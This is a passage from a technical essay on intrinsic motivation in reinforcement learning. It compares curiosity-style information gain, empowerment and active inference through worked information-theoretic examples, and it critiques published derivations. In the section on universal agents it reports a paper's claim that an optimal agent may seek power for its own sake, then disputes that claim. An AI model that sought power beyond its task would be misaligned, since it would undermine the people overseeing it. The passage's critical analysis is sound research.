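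average state information gain = H(S′|A)

action information = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

The reward for learning about states adds H(S′|A), the same term that the reward for influence subtracts, and the two rewards always sum to H(S′). *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that subtracting H(S′|A) favours actions with predictable results.

Two machines each have two buttons and a coin in plain view. On the first machine, either button tosses the coin. On the second, one button sets the coin to heads and the other sets it to tails. If the agent uses the buttons equally often, H(S′) is 1 bit for both machines. The whole bit is state information gain on the first machine, however often the agent has pressed the buttons, and influence on the second.

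Designers of active inference agents often avoid rewarding such tosses by leaving out the state term. *Scaling active inference* (2019) omits it in its experiments because the agents observe their environments fully. The remaining term is parameter information gain, H(S′|A) − H(S′|A,Θ), which conflicts with rewarding influence only when the agent can't yet predict a result because it hasn't learned the rules.

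*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits the joint information gain about states and parameters into a term for each. With full observation, the joint gain is H(S′|A), which includes the information gained about parameters. For the unfamiliar switch that never fails, the joint gain is 0.722 bits, all of it from learning about the wiring.

The sign of H(S′|A) is adjustable in a third theory of intrinsic motivation, the maximum occupancy principle, in which an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. With a weight of 1 on the variety of actions, its reward for each step is

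H(A|s) + β·H(S′|s,A)

A positive β rewards unpredictable results, as state information gain does. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that a negative β gives an approximation to empowerment. With β = −1, the reward is action information with H(A|s) in place of H(S′|s). The two entropies are equal for a switch that the agent uses evenly, but not in the corner of a grid. An agent choosing evenly among five actions in the corner has H(A|s) = 2.32 bits but H(S′|s) = 1.37 bits, because three of the actions leave it where it is. The approximation therefore rewards the agent there for having several ways to stay put.

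Kiefer argues that maximizing empowerment and minimizing expected free energy are closely related, and uses the phrase "state information gain" for I(Π;S), which is how much the policy determines the state. By the definitions used here, I(Π;S) is influence, and an agent that knows its own policy learns nothing from it. Kiefer also equates I(Π;O) with I(Π;S) minus the ambiguity. This does not hold in general. Suppose the coin is glued heads up and the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. No policy affects either the coin or the reading, so I(Π;O) = 0, but Kiefer's formula gives −0.469 bits. The relation that does hold follows from the chain rule:

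I(Π;O) = I(Π;S) − I(Π;S|O)

Influence over the observation equals influence over the state minus the influence that the observation does not reveal. This unrevealed influence is different from the noise in the sensor.

### An archive and a control panel

Epistemic value and empowerment can each be large while the other is zero. For example, an archive might have ten pages with a random 0 or 1 on each. A window shows the pages one at a time in a fixed order, and nobody can alter them. A reader expects to learn 1 bit from each page, or 10 bits in all, but has no empowerment.

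Now suppose a control panel has ten switches, each with its own lamp. The operator can see all the lamps, knows the wiring, and can set every switch in one step. The operator can produce any of the 2¹⁰ possible lamp patterns, so the panel gives 10 bits of empowerment. For any particular plan, though, the operator knows in advance what the lamps will show and has nothing to learn. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that the gap between epistemic value and empowerment can be any number of bits in either direction.

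A visitor who watches the panel without knowing the operator's plan can learn up to 10 bits from the lamps. I(S;O) includes these bits, but I(S;O|Π) excludes them because the lamps show the operator only what the operator has just decided.

The archive example depends on the fixed order of the pages. Suppose the reader can instead choose which of two unnumbered pages to look at. Before the reader has seen either page, the choice doesn't change what the reader expects to see, so I(A;O) = 0. If the reader later learns which page has a 0 and which has a 1, the choice determines what the reader sees, which gives 1 bit of influence over observations. The reader still can't alter the archive, so empowerment over the pages' contents is still zero. Whether an environment offers any control can therefore depend on whether empowerment is measured over the agent's observations or over the state of the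 environment.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) points out that information may not help with any particular goal, whether it is 10 bits of learning or 10 bits of control. For example, an agent at the panel might control all the lamps and still not know how to open the door.

### When they are equal, agree or conflict

The identities make it possible to state the conditions for agreement exactly. For a given distribution over policies, let V = H(O) be the variety of observations and U = H(O|Π) the part that remains unpredictable when the policy is known. Let N be the part that would remain unpredictable even if the agent also knew everything that counts as learning. If states and parameters both count, N is the noise in the sensor. If only parameters count, N also includes chance events in the world. Then

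influence = V − U

learning = U − N

The two are equal exactly when U = (V + N)/2. For a switch that never fails, this happens when the agent is about 89 per cent sure of the wiring, and a press is then worth half a bit of each. They are also equal when both are zero, for example when the agent is stuck in a place it understands completely, or when its only sensor is broken. In all these cases only the amounts match, because the bits are still about different variables.

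The two quantities measure information about the same variable only if the agent has to infer its own action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* simulates agents that keep no record of their actions and infer them from their observations, as some theories of motor control suggest people do. Suppose such an agent has set the switch that works 90 per cent of the time, choosing each position with equal probability. When it looks at the lamp, it learns 0.531 bits about its own action. This is the information gain about a hidden cause, the action information and the capacity of the switch. If the agent had favoured one position, the information gain and the action information would still be equal, but both would be below the capacity.

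Agents can manage quite well without a record of their actions. In a T-maze whose rules they had to learn, ten such agents all reached the goal in every episode from the 36th on, and ten agents with a record achieved this only slightly earlier. But even agents without a record evaluate each future plan by assuming they will follow it, so their expected free energy contains information gain given π and no reward for influence.

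Two options can have very different amounts of learning and influence and still come in the same order. Write ΔV, ΔU and ΔN for the changes in V, U and N when the agent goes from one option to another. The new option is better for both learning and influence exactly when

ΔN < ΔU < ΔV

and worse for both when the inequalities run the other way. In words, the new option has to add unpredictability that the agent can learn from, and it has to add even more variety. If ΔU is larger than both of the others, the new option offers more to learn and less influence. If it is smaller than both, the new option offers more influence and less to learn. If ΔU equals one of them, there is a tie on learning or on influence.

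The following options illustrate this. The agent is certain that no switch ever fails, so N is zero throughout, and anything the agent learns is about the wiring.

| Option | V | U | Influence (bits) | Learning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch, wiring known | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One switch, wiring 80% likely to be normal | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Three switches, each 95% likely to be normal | 3 | 0.859 | 2.141 | 0.859 |

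A curious agent and an agent that seeks empowerment would both choose the three switches, because they offer more to learn and more to control than either single switch. If only the single switches are available, the agents disagree. Both single switches have the same V and the same N, so the one with the higher U offers more bits of learning and equally fewer bits of influence. The two agents will always disagree about options that are equally varied and equally noisy, unless the options also have the same U.

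Sometimes one quantity is zero everywhere while the other still varies. In a deterministic world that the agent knows and sees completely, every plan has an epistemic value of zero, but empowerment is still higher in an open field than in a corner. Empowerment is zero everywhere in a world that the agent can only watch, though a clear view still has more epistemic value than a poor one.

These conditions assume that both quantities refer to the same actions, and they use influence at one distribution, which equals empowerment only if that distribution maximises influence for each option. An agent that follows the formulas of Biehl and colleagues compares what it will learn on the way to a place with what it could do after arriving, and the identities do not connect those two numbers. Given a choice between the archive and the panel, an agent driven by curiosity would go to the archive and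 one driven by empowerment would go to the panel. If the panel were installed in the archive's reading room, both would go to that room. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found this kind of agreement in a grid world with two uncertain food sources, where an active inference agent and an empowerment agent both tended to stay around a single source.

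## The claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference

If one quantity were a special case of the other, we would expect the two kinds of agent to behave alike sometimes. An appendix to *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston and colleagues, *Neural Computation*, March 2021) claims that empowerment is "a special case of active inference, when we can ignore risk", meaning when all policies are equally risky. Kiefer quotes this sentence and builds on it. The algebra behind the claim is correct, but it proves something narrower than the sentence suggests.

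### From free energy to empowerment

Expected free energy scores one policy at a time. The appendix instead scores a whole distribution over policies, using a generalized free energy. This is the average expected free energy minus the entropy of the policies, H(Π), so an agent that minimizes it spreads its choices unless it has a reason not to. Preferences concern states, and the ambiguity gets an adjustable weight β (unrelated to the β of the maximum occupancy principle):

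F = R + β·H(O|S) − H(Π)

R is the average risk, the mean of D(q(s|π)‖p̃(s)) over the policies the agent might follow. In ordinary active inference, β = 1.

Friston and colleagues then choose a particular value for the weight:

β = H(Π|S) / H(O|S)

The numerator is how uncertain someone would be about the agent's policy after seeing the state it led to. With this choice, β·H(O|S) becomes H(Π|S). Since H(Π) − H(Π|S) = I(Π;S),

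F = R − I(Π;S)

The appendix calls I(Π;S) empowerment. If every policy has the same risk, R does not depend on how the agent chooses among them, so the agent can lower F only by raising I(Π;S).

The argument's value of β, its use of the name "empowerment" for I(Π;S), and its condition of equal risk need checking.

### The weight on ambiguity

For Friston and colleagues, β describes what kind of system the agent is. When β is 0, you can tell from the final state which policy led to it, as in a classical physical system that follows a single path. β is positive for "mice and men", because knowing where they are now does not tell you how they got there. But this does not require β to equal 1, the value used in ordinary expected free energy. In the examples below, the agent uses each action equally often.

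| Situation | H(Π\|S) | H(O\|S) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that never fails, lamp read through a sensor that is right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Switch that works 90% of the time, same sensor | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Corner of a grid, five actions, agent sees its position | 0.951 | 0 | Undefined |

In the corner, several actions have the same result, but the ambiguity is zero, so multiplying it by any value of β gives zero rather than 0.951.

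β also changes with the agent's behaviour. If the agent in the second row sets the switch to "on" nine times in ten, H(Π|S) falls to 0.258 bits and β falls to 0.55. A designer therefore cannot fix β and then minimize F, because each candidate distribution over policies comes with its own β.

I(Π;S) depends only on policies and states, so the quality of the agent's sensor has no effect on it. According to the appendix, empowerment has an epistemic side, because I(Π;S) = H(Π) − β·H(O|S) seems to reward low ambiguity. But if the agent gets a better sensor, H(O|S) falls and β rises by the same factor, so their product is still H(Π|S) and the lower ambiguity does not increase I(Π;S).

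With β = 1, the generalized free energy rearranges to

F = D(q(s)‖p̃(s)) + H(O|S) − H(Π|S)

where q(s) is the agent's prediction of the state averaged over its policies. An agent that minimizes this has a reason to increase H(Π|S), the part of its choice that leaves no trace in the world. Empowerment subtracts exactly that part. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. Let the agent see the outcome directly and prefer both outcomes equally. Every action then has a risk of 1 bit and no ambiguity, so the condition of equal risk holds. Ordinary active inference uses all 100 actions equally often, which gives 0.081 bits of action information. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit.

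If all policies have the same score, the scores cancel and the agent follows its habits. It reaches its full empowerment only if those habits are already the best mix. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) relates expected free energy to six other frameworks, including reinforcement learning and rate-distortion theory, but not to empowerment.

### Why the empowerment term cancels

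Suppose we grant the special value of β. The formula F = R − I(Π;S) still looks as though it rewards influence, but the average risk contains the same influence with the opposite sign. To see this, put the averaged prediction q(s) between the two distributions that risk compares:

R = E[log₂ q(s|π)/q(s)] + E[log₂ q(s)/p̃(s)] = I(Π;S) + D(q(s)‖p̃(s))

Substituting this into the formula for F gives

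F = D(q(s)‖p̃(s))

The objective no longer includes the agent's influence. It only compares the states the agent expects to reach, averaged over everything it might do, with the states it prefers. It no longer includes observations either, so with this β it makes no difference whether the agent's sensor works. The objective that is supposed to connect empowerment with active inference therefore contains no epistemic value.

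Friston and colleagues come close to saying this. Under a diagram of the terms, they note that at steady state, when the predicted states match the preferred ones, risk becomes the mutual information between policies and states. R − I(Π;S) is then zero, however much or little influence the agent has.

A lamp with three buttons illustrates the effect of the cancellation. One button turns the lamp on, one turns it off, and the third does either with equal probability. The agent prefers the lamp to be on half the time and observes it through a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time.

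| How the agent uses the buttons | Average risk (bits) | I(Π;S) (bits) | β | F (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "random" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Random" half the time, "on" and "off" a quarter each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.13 | 0 |
| "On" and "off" equally often | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "on" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows have the same free energy, so an agent that minimizes F is indifferent between complete control of the lamp and none. An ordinary active inference agent picks the second row, because the random button has the lowest risk. An agent that used the buttons to achieve its empowerment would never press "random".

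### What equal risk requires

The random button breaks the condition of equal risk, because it has a risk of zero and the others have a risk of 1 bit. If all the available policies do have the same risk c, then R = c for any mix and

F = c − I(Π;S)

This is consistent with the cancellation. It means that, in this case, the mix that brings the predicted states closest to the preferred ones also has the most influence.

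Equal risk also makes the name "empowerment" accurate. For an arbitrary distribution over policies, I(Π;S) is only action information. But when the agent minimizes F under equal risk, it maximizes I(Π;S) over all the distributions available to it, and that maximum is empowerment.

It is tempting to treat equal risk as another way of saying that the agent has no preferences. It is a stronger condition. With no preference among K states, the risk of a policy is log₂ K − H(S|π), so policies are equally risky only if they are equally unpredictable. The door that opens on half of pushes fails this test:

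| Preferred probability of an open door | Risk of leaving alone (bits) | Risk of pushing (bits) | Pushing under the lowest F | Action information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no preference) | 1 | 0 | Always | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.322 | 0.322 | Always | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 40% of the time | 0.322 |

An agent with no preference between an open and a closed door always pushes, because only then are the two outcomes equally likely. Since its action never varies, the mutual information between its action and the result is zero bits. It achieves its empowerment of 0.322 bits only if it wants the door to be open exactly 20 per cent of the time.

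That figure is how often the door ends up open when the agent uses the mix of actions that achieves capacity. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm stops when, for every action still in use, the distribution of results differs from the average distribution by the same amount, which is the capacity. If the agent's preferred distribution is that average, this difference is also the risk, so every policy in the mix has a risk equal to the empowerment.

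Policies outside the mix have the same risk as those in it, or less. The random button is one of these policies, so the lamp fails the test even though the agent's preferences are right. Matching preferences are enough only if no policy has a lower risk than the capacity.

They are not necessary either. Suppose the lamp has only the "on" and "off" buttons, and the agent would like it to be green half the time, on a quarter of the time and off a quarter of the time, although no button makes it green. Both buttons then have a risk of 2 bits. The lowest achievable F is 1 bit, and the agent still reaches it by using the two buttons equally often. In general, the shared risk can be higher than the capacity but never lower, because F is a divergence and cannot be negative.

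To use this result in a noisy world, a designer would first have to solve for the capacity to find the right preferences, so active inference would be reproducing an answer the designer had already put in. The answer also changes from place to place, since the best mix at a door is different from the best mix at a lamp.

Deterministic worlds are much kinder to the claim. If each policy leads to one state for certain and the agent has no preference among K states, every policy has a risk of log₂ K. The lowest free energy the agent can achieve from a state s is then

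log₂ K − Emp(s)

In the 100-cell maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, the lowest achievable F would range from 1.12 bits at the best position to 3.18 bits at the worst. An agent that ranked positions by this value would put them in the same order as one that ranked them by empowerment. I(Π;S) and the classical definition coincide in this kind of world, for which empowerment was first calculated.

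But an agent that minimizes F chooses a distribution over plans from its current position rather than ranking positions. Suppose it is at a fork between two rooms with four buttons each. The buttons in the left room have four different results, and those in the right room all have the same result. The agent has no preference among the five possible final states, so each of its eight plans has a risk of 2.32 bits.

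| Agent | How often it goes left |
|---|---|
| Ordinary active inference (β = 1) | 1/2 |
| Lowest F with the special β | 4/5 |
| Choosing the room with the higher empowerment | Always |

The agent with the special β acts to make all five results equally likely, so it visits the right room one time in five to produce the result only that room offers. An agent that scores the rooms by empowerment never goes right, because the left room scores 2 bits and the right room scores 0.

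The recursive planning that is the main subject of *Sophisticated Inference* does not change the first row. At each step, the planner adds the average score of the actions it expects to take later. When those scores are all equal, their average is the same whether the actions lead to four results or one.

### The opposite sign in the same appendix

A few pages before the corollary on empowerment, Friston and colleagues prove a bound in which influence is penalized. They start from the generalized free energy with β = 1 and treat the ambiguity as part of a prior over policies, which makes policies that lead to clear observations more probable in advance. Free energy is then the average risk over states plus the divergence of the agent's policies from this prior.

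The divergence cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Risk over states is never less than risk over observations, which lowers the bound again. The average risk over observations then splits in the same way as the risk over states did:

F ≥ E[D(q(o|π)‖p̃(o))] = D(q(o)‖p̃(o)) + I(Π;O)

(The first step needs a prior that sums to 1. The prior in the appendix does not in general sum to 1, but normalizing it only adds a constant to F.) Friston and colleagues also drop I(Π;O) to reach the bound they want. They conclude that when free energy reaches this bound, "policies and outcomes become independent", which means the agent has no influence over what it observes.

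So minimizing free energy maximizes influence in one passage and removes it in another. Both derivations can be right because they divide up the risk differently. The average risk already includes influence as a positive term. The earlier passage shows that term separately, while the corollary leaves it inside R and subtracts an equal amount outside R.

Whether the agent can get rid of its influence depends on its policies. If it has only the "on" and "off" buttons and prefers the lamp to be on half the time, ordinary active inference uses both buttons equally often and has 1 bit of influence over the lamp. It never reaches the bound without I(Π;O), because neither button leaves the result to chance. Adding the random button lets the agent leave the result to chance, and its influence drops to 0.5 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit with or without the extra button.

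### Policy entropy and controllable states

Kiefer reaches a similar conclusion without the special β. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the idea that an agent has to infer its own policy, just as it infers hidden states. Variational inference keeps beliefs as spread out as the evidence allows, so the agent should keep its distribution over policies spread out too. Minimizing the term −H(Π) in the generalized free energy has this effect. Kiefer uses the term to answer proponents of the maximum occupancy principle, who object that active inference settles on a single policy. An agent with this term keeps a range of policies open to it, and if it also seeks states that it can control, it has both ingredients of empowerment.

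There are worlds where this works exactly. On the panel of ten switches, anyone who sees the lamps can work out the setting, so

H(Π) = I(Π;S) = I(Π;O)

If the operator has no preference among the patterns, all settings have the same expected free energy. Ordinary active inference then uses them equally often and achieves the full 10 bits of empowerment without a special value of β. In this case, the entropy of the policies is equal to their influence.

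The trouble starts when several policies have the same result. Kiefer's derivation depends on the equation

I(Π;O) = H(Π) − H(O|Π)

which appears in the preprint by Kiefer and remains in the published article. Both entropies should belong to the same variable, as they do earlier in Kiefer's article, but this equation takes the first from the policies and the second from the observations. Ten buttons that do nothing, beside a lamp that is always off, give H(Π) = 3.32 bits and H(O|Π) = 0. By this equation, the agent has 3.32 bits of influence over a lamp that it cannot affect.

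The equation is the approximation to empowerment from the maximum occupancy principle, with observations in place of states. It has the same weakness when actions are redundant.

The drive for controllable states has a different problem. Kiefer obtains it from a term that penalizes H(S|Π), the unpredictability of the state once the policy is known. But expected free energy contains the same entropy with the opposite sign, as another equation in Kiefer's article shows:

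G(π) = E[−log₂ p̃(o,s)] − H(S|π)

For a given first term, the agent therefore prefers policies whose results it cannot predict. In the earlier example, both buttons on one machine toss a coin, while the buttons on the other set it to heads or to tails. If the agent sees the coin and has no preference about it, each tossing button has an expected free energy of 0 bits and each setting button has 1 bit. Given all four buttons, an ordinary active inference agent would use the tossing machine two-thirds of the time. An agent that wanted to control the coin would use the setting machine.

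Kiefer also offers a more direct link. Without preferences, minimizing expected free energy maximizes the information that observations give about states. Kiefer argues that, since actions determine how states change, the agent in effect chooses states to maximize the information between actions and observations. This step replaces I(S;O|π), the learning part of I(S;O), with I(Π;O), the separate influence part. For example, a reader choosing between an archive with a clear window and one with a dirty window can control how much they learn without gaining any influence over the pages.

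Kiefer expects the behaviour of the two kinds of agent to differ significantly in practice, because an active inference agent normally has preferences, and an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open.

### Universal agents

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) connects empowerment and free energy through AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI requires unlimited computation. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids some of the planning by learning to predict its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that penalizes the divergence between the optimal policy π* and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, ζ.

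What they equate is this penalty and the error in an estimate of empowerment. In their formula,

variational empowerment = empowerment − E[Σ D(π*‖ζ)]

where the sum is over the steps of the plan. Variational empowerment is the kind of lower bound that Mohamed and Rezende used, in which a model guesses the actions from their result. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π*, the divergence goes to zero and the bound rises to meet the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an optimal agent maximizes empowerment, and that it may therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for the sake of reward.

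The conclusion does not follow, because closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate without increasing empowerment itself. Their formula maximizes over the model that makes the guesses, not over the places the agent might go. An agent in a trap can predict its own behaviour perfectly, and its variational empowerment will then equal its empowerment, which is zero. AIXI would even enter such a trap if doing so gave the highest reward.

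Their formula also may not measure empowerment at all. To get the divergence between π* and ζ, they replace the probability of the actions given their result with the probability that the policy assigned to each action beforehand. For a single action, these are the probabilities the agent started with, so the result adds no information and the formula gives an empowerment of zero, even for a switch that never fails. Over several steps, the formula measures how much the agent's actions depend on what it has observed along the way, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity. For example, an agent that raises cards to match a randomly flashing lamp is highly plastic.

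Taking their definition of the result literally does not help. They use the agent's history as the result and define a history as including the agent's actions. The history therefore determines the actions, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the actions, and the ten dead buttons would again be worth 3.32 bits.

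## When learning brings control and control brings learning

An agent that cares only about control may still need to learn. A visitor to a factory, for example, cannot control a machine without finding out what its levers do. An agent that cares only about learning may likewise need some control, as when it has to open a locked cabinet to find out what is inside.

Researchers disagree about whether seeking control gives an agent a reason to explore, and the answer depends on how the agent plans. As Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) recount in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2010 that seeking control does not encourage exploration, because maximizing empowerment does not imply maximizing information gain. Salge and colleagues later speculated that it might, because an agent has to model its surroundings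 accurately before it can control what it senses. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still describes empowerment as an alternative to gathering observations that improve a model.

### What ignorance costs in influence

Take an agent that knows its state s but not the rules θ, and that draws its action independently of θ. The two ways of expanding I(A,Θ;S′), which we used for the unfamiliar switch, give

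I(A;S′|Θ) − I(A;S′) = I(Θ;S′|A) − I(Θ;S′)

The left side is the influence that the agent loses by not knowing the rules. Because A and Θ are independent, it also equals I(A;Θ|S′), which cannot be negative. So for any mix of actions, I(A;S′) is at most I(A;S′|Θ), and the same is true of their maxima. An agent that knew the rules could also choose a different mix for each θ, which can only help. Therefore

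max I(A;S′) ≤ max I(A;S′|Θ) ≤ E[max I(A;S′|θ)]

The left term is empowerment under the agent's beliefs. The middle term is the highest action information that a single mix can achieve, on average, for someone who knows θ. The right term is the average true empowerment over all the rules the agent considers possible.

| Device | Empowerment under beliefs | Best action information given θ | Average true empowerment | Learned from one test | Expected empowerment after the test |
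|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that never fails, wiring 80% likely to be normal | 0.278 | 1 | 1 | 0.722 | 1 |
| Switch equally likely to work perfectly or to be dead, with the lamp off | 0.322 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three buttons, one of which turns the lamp on while the others turn it off | 0 | 0.918 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.548 |
| Two buttons that both toss a coin of unknown bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.279 | 0 |

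(All values are in bits. The agent considers each of the three buttons equally likely to be the one that turns the lamp on. To test the switch that may be dead, it sets the switch to "on".)

The inequality holds on average over the agent's beliefs, so the agent can still overestimate its control in a particular world. If it is 95 per cent sure that a dead switch works, it calculates an empowerment of 0.857 bits when the true value is zero.

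An agent that wants only control can ignore the bias of the coin in the last row. A toss teaches the agent 0.279 bits about the bias, but someone who didn't know which button the agent had pressed would learn just as much. The right side of the identity is therefore zero, and knowing the bias would not increase the agent's influence. With the switch in the first row, someone who sees only the lamp learns nothing about the wiring, so everything the agent learns is relevant to control.

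### Testing a device in order to use it

On average, an observation cannot lower empowerment under the agent's beliefs. The proof is the same as before, with the observation in place of θ. A particular observation can still lower it, as when the agent learns that a switch is dead and its estimated empowerment falls from 0.322 bits to zero.

Whether the agent uses this depends on its planning. Suppose it can enter one of two rooms. The first has a familiar switch that works 90 per cent of the time, which gives an empowerment of 0.531 bits. The second has the switch from the first row of the table. An agent that goes where its empowerment is currently highest will choose the familiar switch and never learn how the other one works.

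An agent that adds up its expected empowerment over several steps, and accounts for how its beliefs will change, can favor the unfamiliar switch. In the second room, it expects 0.278 bits at the first step and 1 bit at every step after its first press. Over two steps, that totals 1.278 bits, compared with 1.062 for the familiar switch. If the agent has no idea which way the wiring goes, it expects 0 bits at the first step, and the unfamiliar switch has the higher total only from the third step, with 2 bits against 1.59.

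The same thing happens within empowerment itself if its definition allows plans that react to what the agent observes. Suppose the agent may press the unfamiliar switch twice, and only the final state of the lamp counts. If the agent must fix its plan in advance, its empowerment is 0.278 bits, because the first press is wasted. An agent that can react needs no separate reward for learning, because it can use the first press to discover the wiring and the second to set the lamp as it likes, which raises its empowerment to 1 bit.

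Schmidhuber's doubt therefore applies to agents that are short-sighted or plan with fixed beliefs, and Salge's conjecture to agents that foresee their own learning. The formula max I(A;O′|π), in the scheme of Biehl and colleagues, belongs with the former. It averages over everything the agent might see during the plan π before it takes the maximum, so a plan gets no credit for what the agent will find out. To give that credit, a program has to take the maximum separately for each possible observation o and then average:

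E[max I(A;O′|o,π)]

Foresight does not help an agent whose model contains only a single best guess about the rules. If the agent assumes the wiring is normal, it calculates an empowerment of 1 bit and has no reason to test anything. Massari and colleagues point out a related limitation in one neural-network method for estimating empowerment. The method assumes a fixed amount of noise in the channel, and they conclude that it cannot drive exploration. With fixed noise, the estimate does not fall when the agent is ignorant, so the agent cannot raise it by learning.

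The inequality covers only what the agent learns from a test, but a test can also do damage. An agent that might jam a switch by trying it has to weigh the control it could lose against the control it could gain.

### Rewarding a better estimate of control

*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) makes this kind of learning the goal. Its agent seeks empowerment gain, which is an improvement in its estimator of its own empowerment. The estimate can improve even when it goes down, as when the agent discovers that a switch is dead and stops overestimating its control. The framework combines novelty, surprise and learning progress (how fast an agent's model is improving) in one formula.

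In simple grid worlds, the agent was still interested in the whole space, but it concentrated on places where its influence seemed greater and avoided traps and noisy areas. In the doctoral thesis *Latent State-Space Models for Control*, Becker-Ehmck (2022) concludes from this that a robot's model only has to simulate the parts of the world that matter for acting on it. Becker-Ehmck tested the thesis's other methods on a real drone and a robot arm, but describes this part as still "theoretical and conceptual". Larger tests could check what such an agent does with a device like the three buttons, where its influence seems to be zero until it has tried one.

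Other researchers calculate the two rewards separately and then combine them. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses either their sum or their product, on the grounds that information gain improves the agent's model of the dynamics, which the agent needs to calculate its empowerment. Both combinations have a problem with the switch that never fails, at least when we calculate them exactly for a single step. As we saw, the sum is 1 bit whatever the agent knows. The product is highest when the agent is about 89 per cent sure of the wiring and zero when it either knows the wiring or has no idea of it, so the agent gets no reward for pressing a completely unfamiliar switch. Agents that learn from rewards over many steps may get around this, because they can also value what a first press makes possible later.

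*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by calculating the empowerment of every state from the true rules before training starts, then giving the agent these values as rewards. The unfamiliar switch is worth 1 bit from the beginning, so the agent has a reason to go there. But calculating the rewards this way requires knowing the wiring in advance.

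### Opening the cabinet

Control can also come before learning, because an agent can make many observations only after it has acted. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as a generalization of joint controllability and observability, since influence counts only if the agent's sensors can register it. If a lamp that the agent can switch on or off is behind a curtain, opening the curtain can raise the agent's empowerment over its observations from zero to 1 bit. An agent that seeks control therefore has a reason to look at things it can affect, while one that seeks knowledge has a reason to open the curtain even if it can't affect anything behind it.

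In a working draft from May 2026, Csaky analyses this situation with what the draft calls bridges, the interfaces through which an agent senses and acts. Each bridge has a side that belongs to the agent and a side that belongs to the world. When a robot looks into a cabinet, the robot sets the direction of its camera, but the cabinet door is part of the world. When it grips a handle, the grip is its own and the friction is not. For one step, the model is

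U = α(A, agent's settings, world's conditions)

O′ = h(S′, agent's settings, world's conditions)

where A is the action the agent intends and U is what actually happens at the actuator. Standard models fold all of this into the probabilities p(s′|s,a) and p(o′|s′). Separating it out makes it possible to say whether an agent fails because it chose a bad camera angle or because somebody closed the door.

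Csaky also collects everything the agent might not know into one hidden variable Z: the starting state, the laws, and every future random event. Together, Z and the policy determine the whole future. Because Z includes noise, noise is also something the agent could learn about, so a designer has to specify which part of Z is worth knowing. Csaky calls this part the target quotient, Q.

Learning everything requires control of the sensing channel when two conditions hold. Let C be the world's side of the sensor, such as the cabinet door. First, the agent can remove all its uncertainty only when C is in certain favourable states, and otherwise some minimum uncertainty remains. Second, C never enters a favourable state by itself. An agent that learns everything must then have positive empowerment over C. If it had none, its actions would make no difference to C, so the door would stay closed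 and the minimum uncertainty would remain.

This conclusion follows almost directly from its premises, but it identifies the kind of control that matters. Opening the door takes 1 bit of control, whether the cabinet holds one page or a whole archive. A thousand bits of control over the lamps in the next room would not open it. So the result gives a curious agent a reason to seek control over particular things, but not empowerment in general.

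A companion result describes how learning brings control. Csaky uses "full authority" to mean that, for every starting state and every target, some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. An agent can't make use of full authority if it doesn't know its starting state and different starting states need different sequences. For example, someone who can turn over the coin under the cup or leave it can produce heads from either face, but has to know which face is up. They wouldn't need to know this if they had an action that works from any state, such as replacing the coin with another one laid heads up.

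### Predicting by overwriting

In the third of Csaky's separations between learning and control, an agent that replaces the coin can predict the final face perfectly without learning what the old coin showed. In the other two, as with the archive and the control panel, an agent can know everything with no empowerment, or have any amount of empowerment and learn nothing.

Overwriting matters because people often treat good prediction as evidence of understanding. Csaky proves how much an agent must have learned in order to predict well. Let V be the final state that the agent predicts and M everything in its memory. If M determines V, the data processing inequality gives

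I(Q;M) ≥ I(Q;V)

To predict the final state perfectly, the agent must have at least as much information about the original Q in memory as the final state retains. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the final face is the original face, so the agent needs 1 bit of memory about it. If the agent replaces the coin, the final face carries no information about the original, and the agent can predict the final face without knowing anything about the original.

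Epistemic value does not reward this shortcut. Once the agent plans to replace the coin, it is already certain of the final face, so looking at it has no expected information gain. An agent that minimizes its prediction errors could still take the shortcut, because replacing the coin brings those errors to zero just as learning its face does.

### Using one objective in place of the other

Since learning and control can each serve the other, a designer might hope to reward just one of them and get both. Csaky gives a bound on what this could cost. Let J₁ and J₂ be two objectives, and let Ω be the difference between the largest and smallest values of J₁ − J₂ over all the available options. If an agent picks an option that is within η of the best for J₁, then

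loss in J₂ ≤ η + Ω

The proof uses only the fact that the difference between J₁ and J₂ changes by at most Ω when the agent switches from one option to another, so a constant difference does not affect it.

In the earlier choice between a switch with known wiring and one whose wiring is 80 per cent likely to be normal, influence minus learning is 1 bit for the known switch and −0.444 bits for the other, so Ω is 1.444 bits. An agent that maximizes influence picks the known switch and gives up 0.722 bits of learning, half of what the bound allows. If the designer had looked only at a switch whose wiring is 89 per cent likely to be normal, where learning and influence are both half a bit, the two objectives would have seemed interchangeable. Csaky stresses that the objectives have to stay close over the whole range of options, not just at one.

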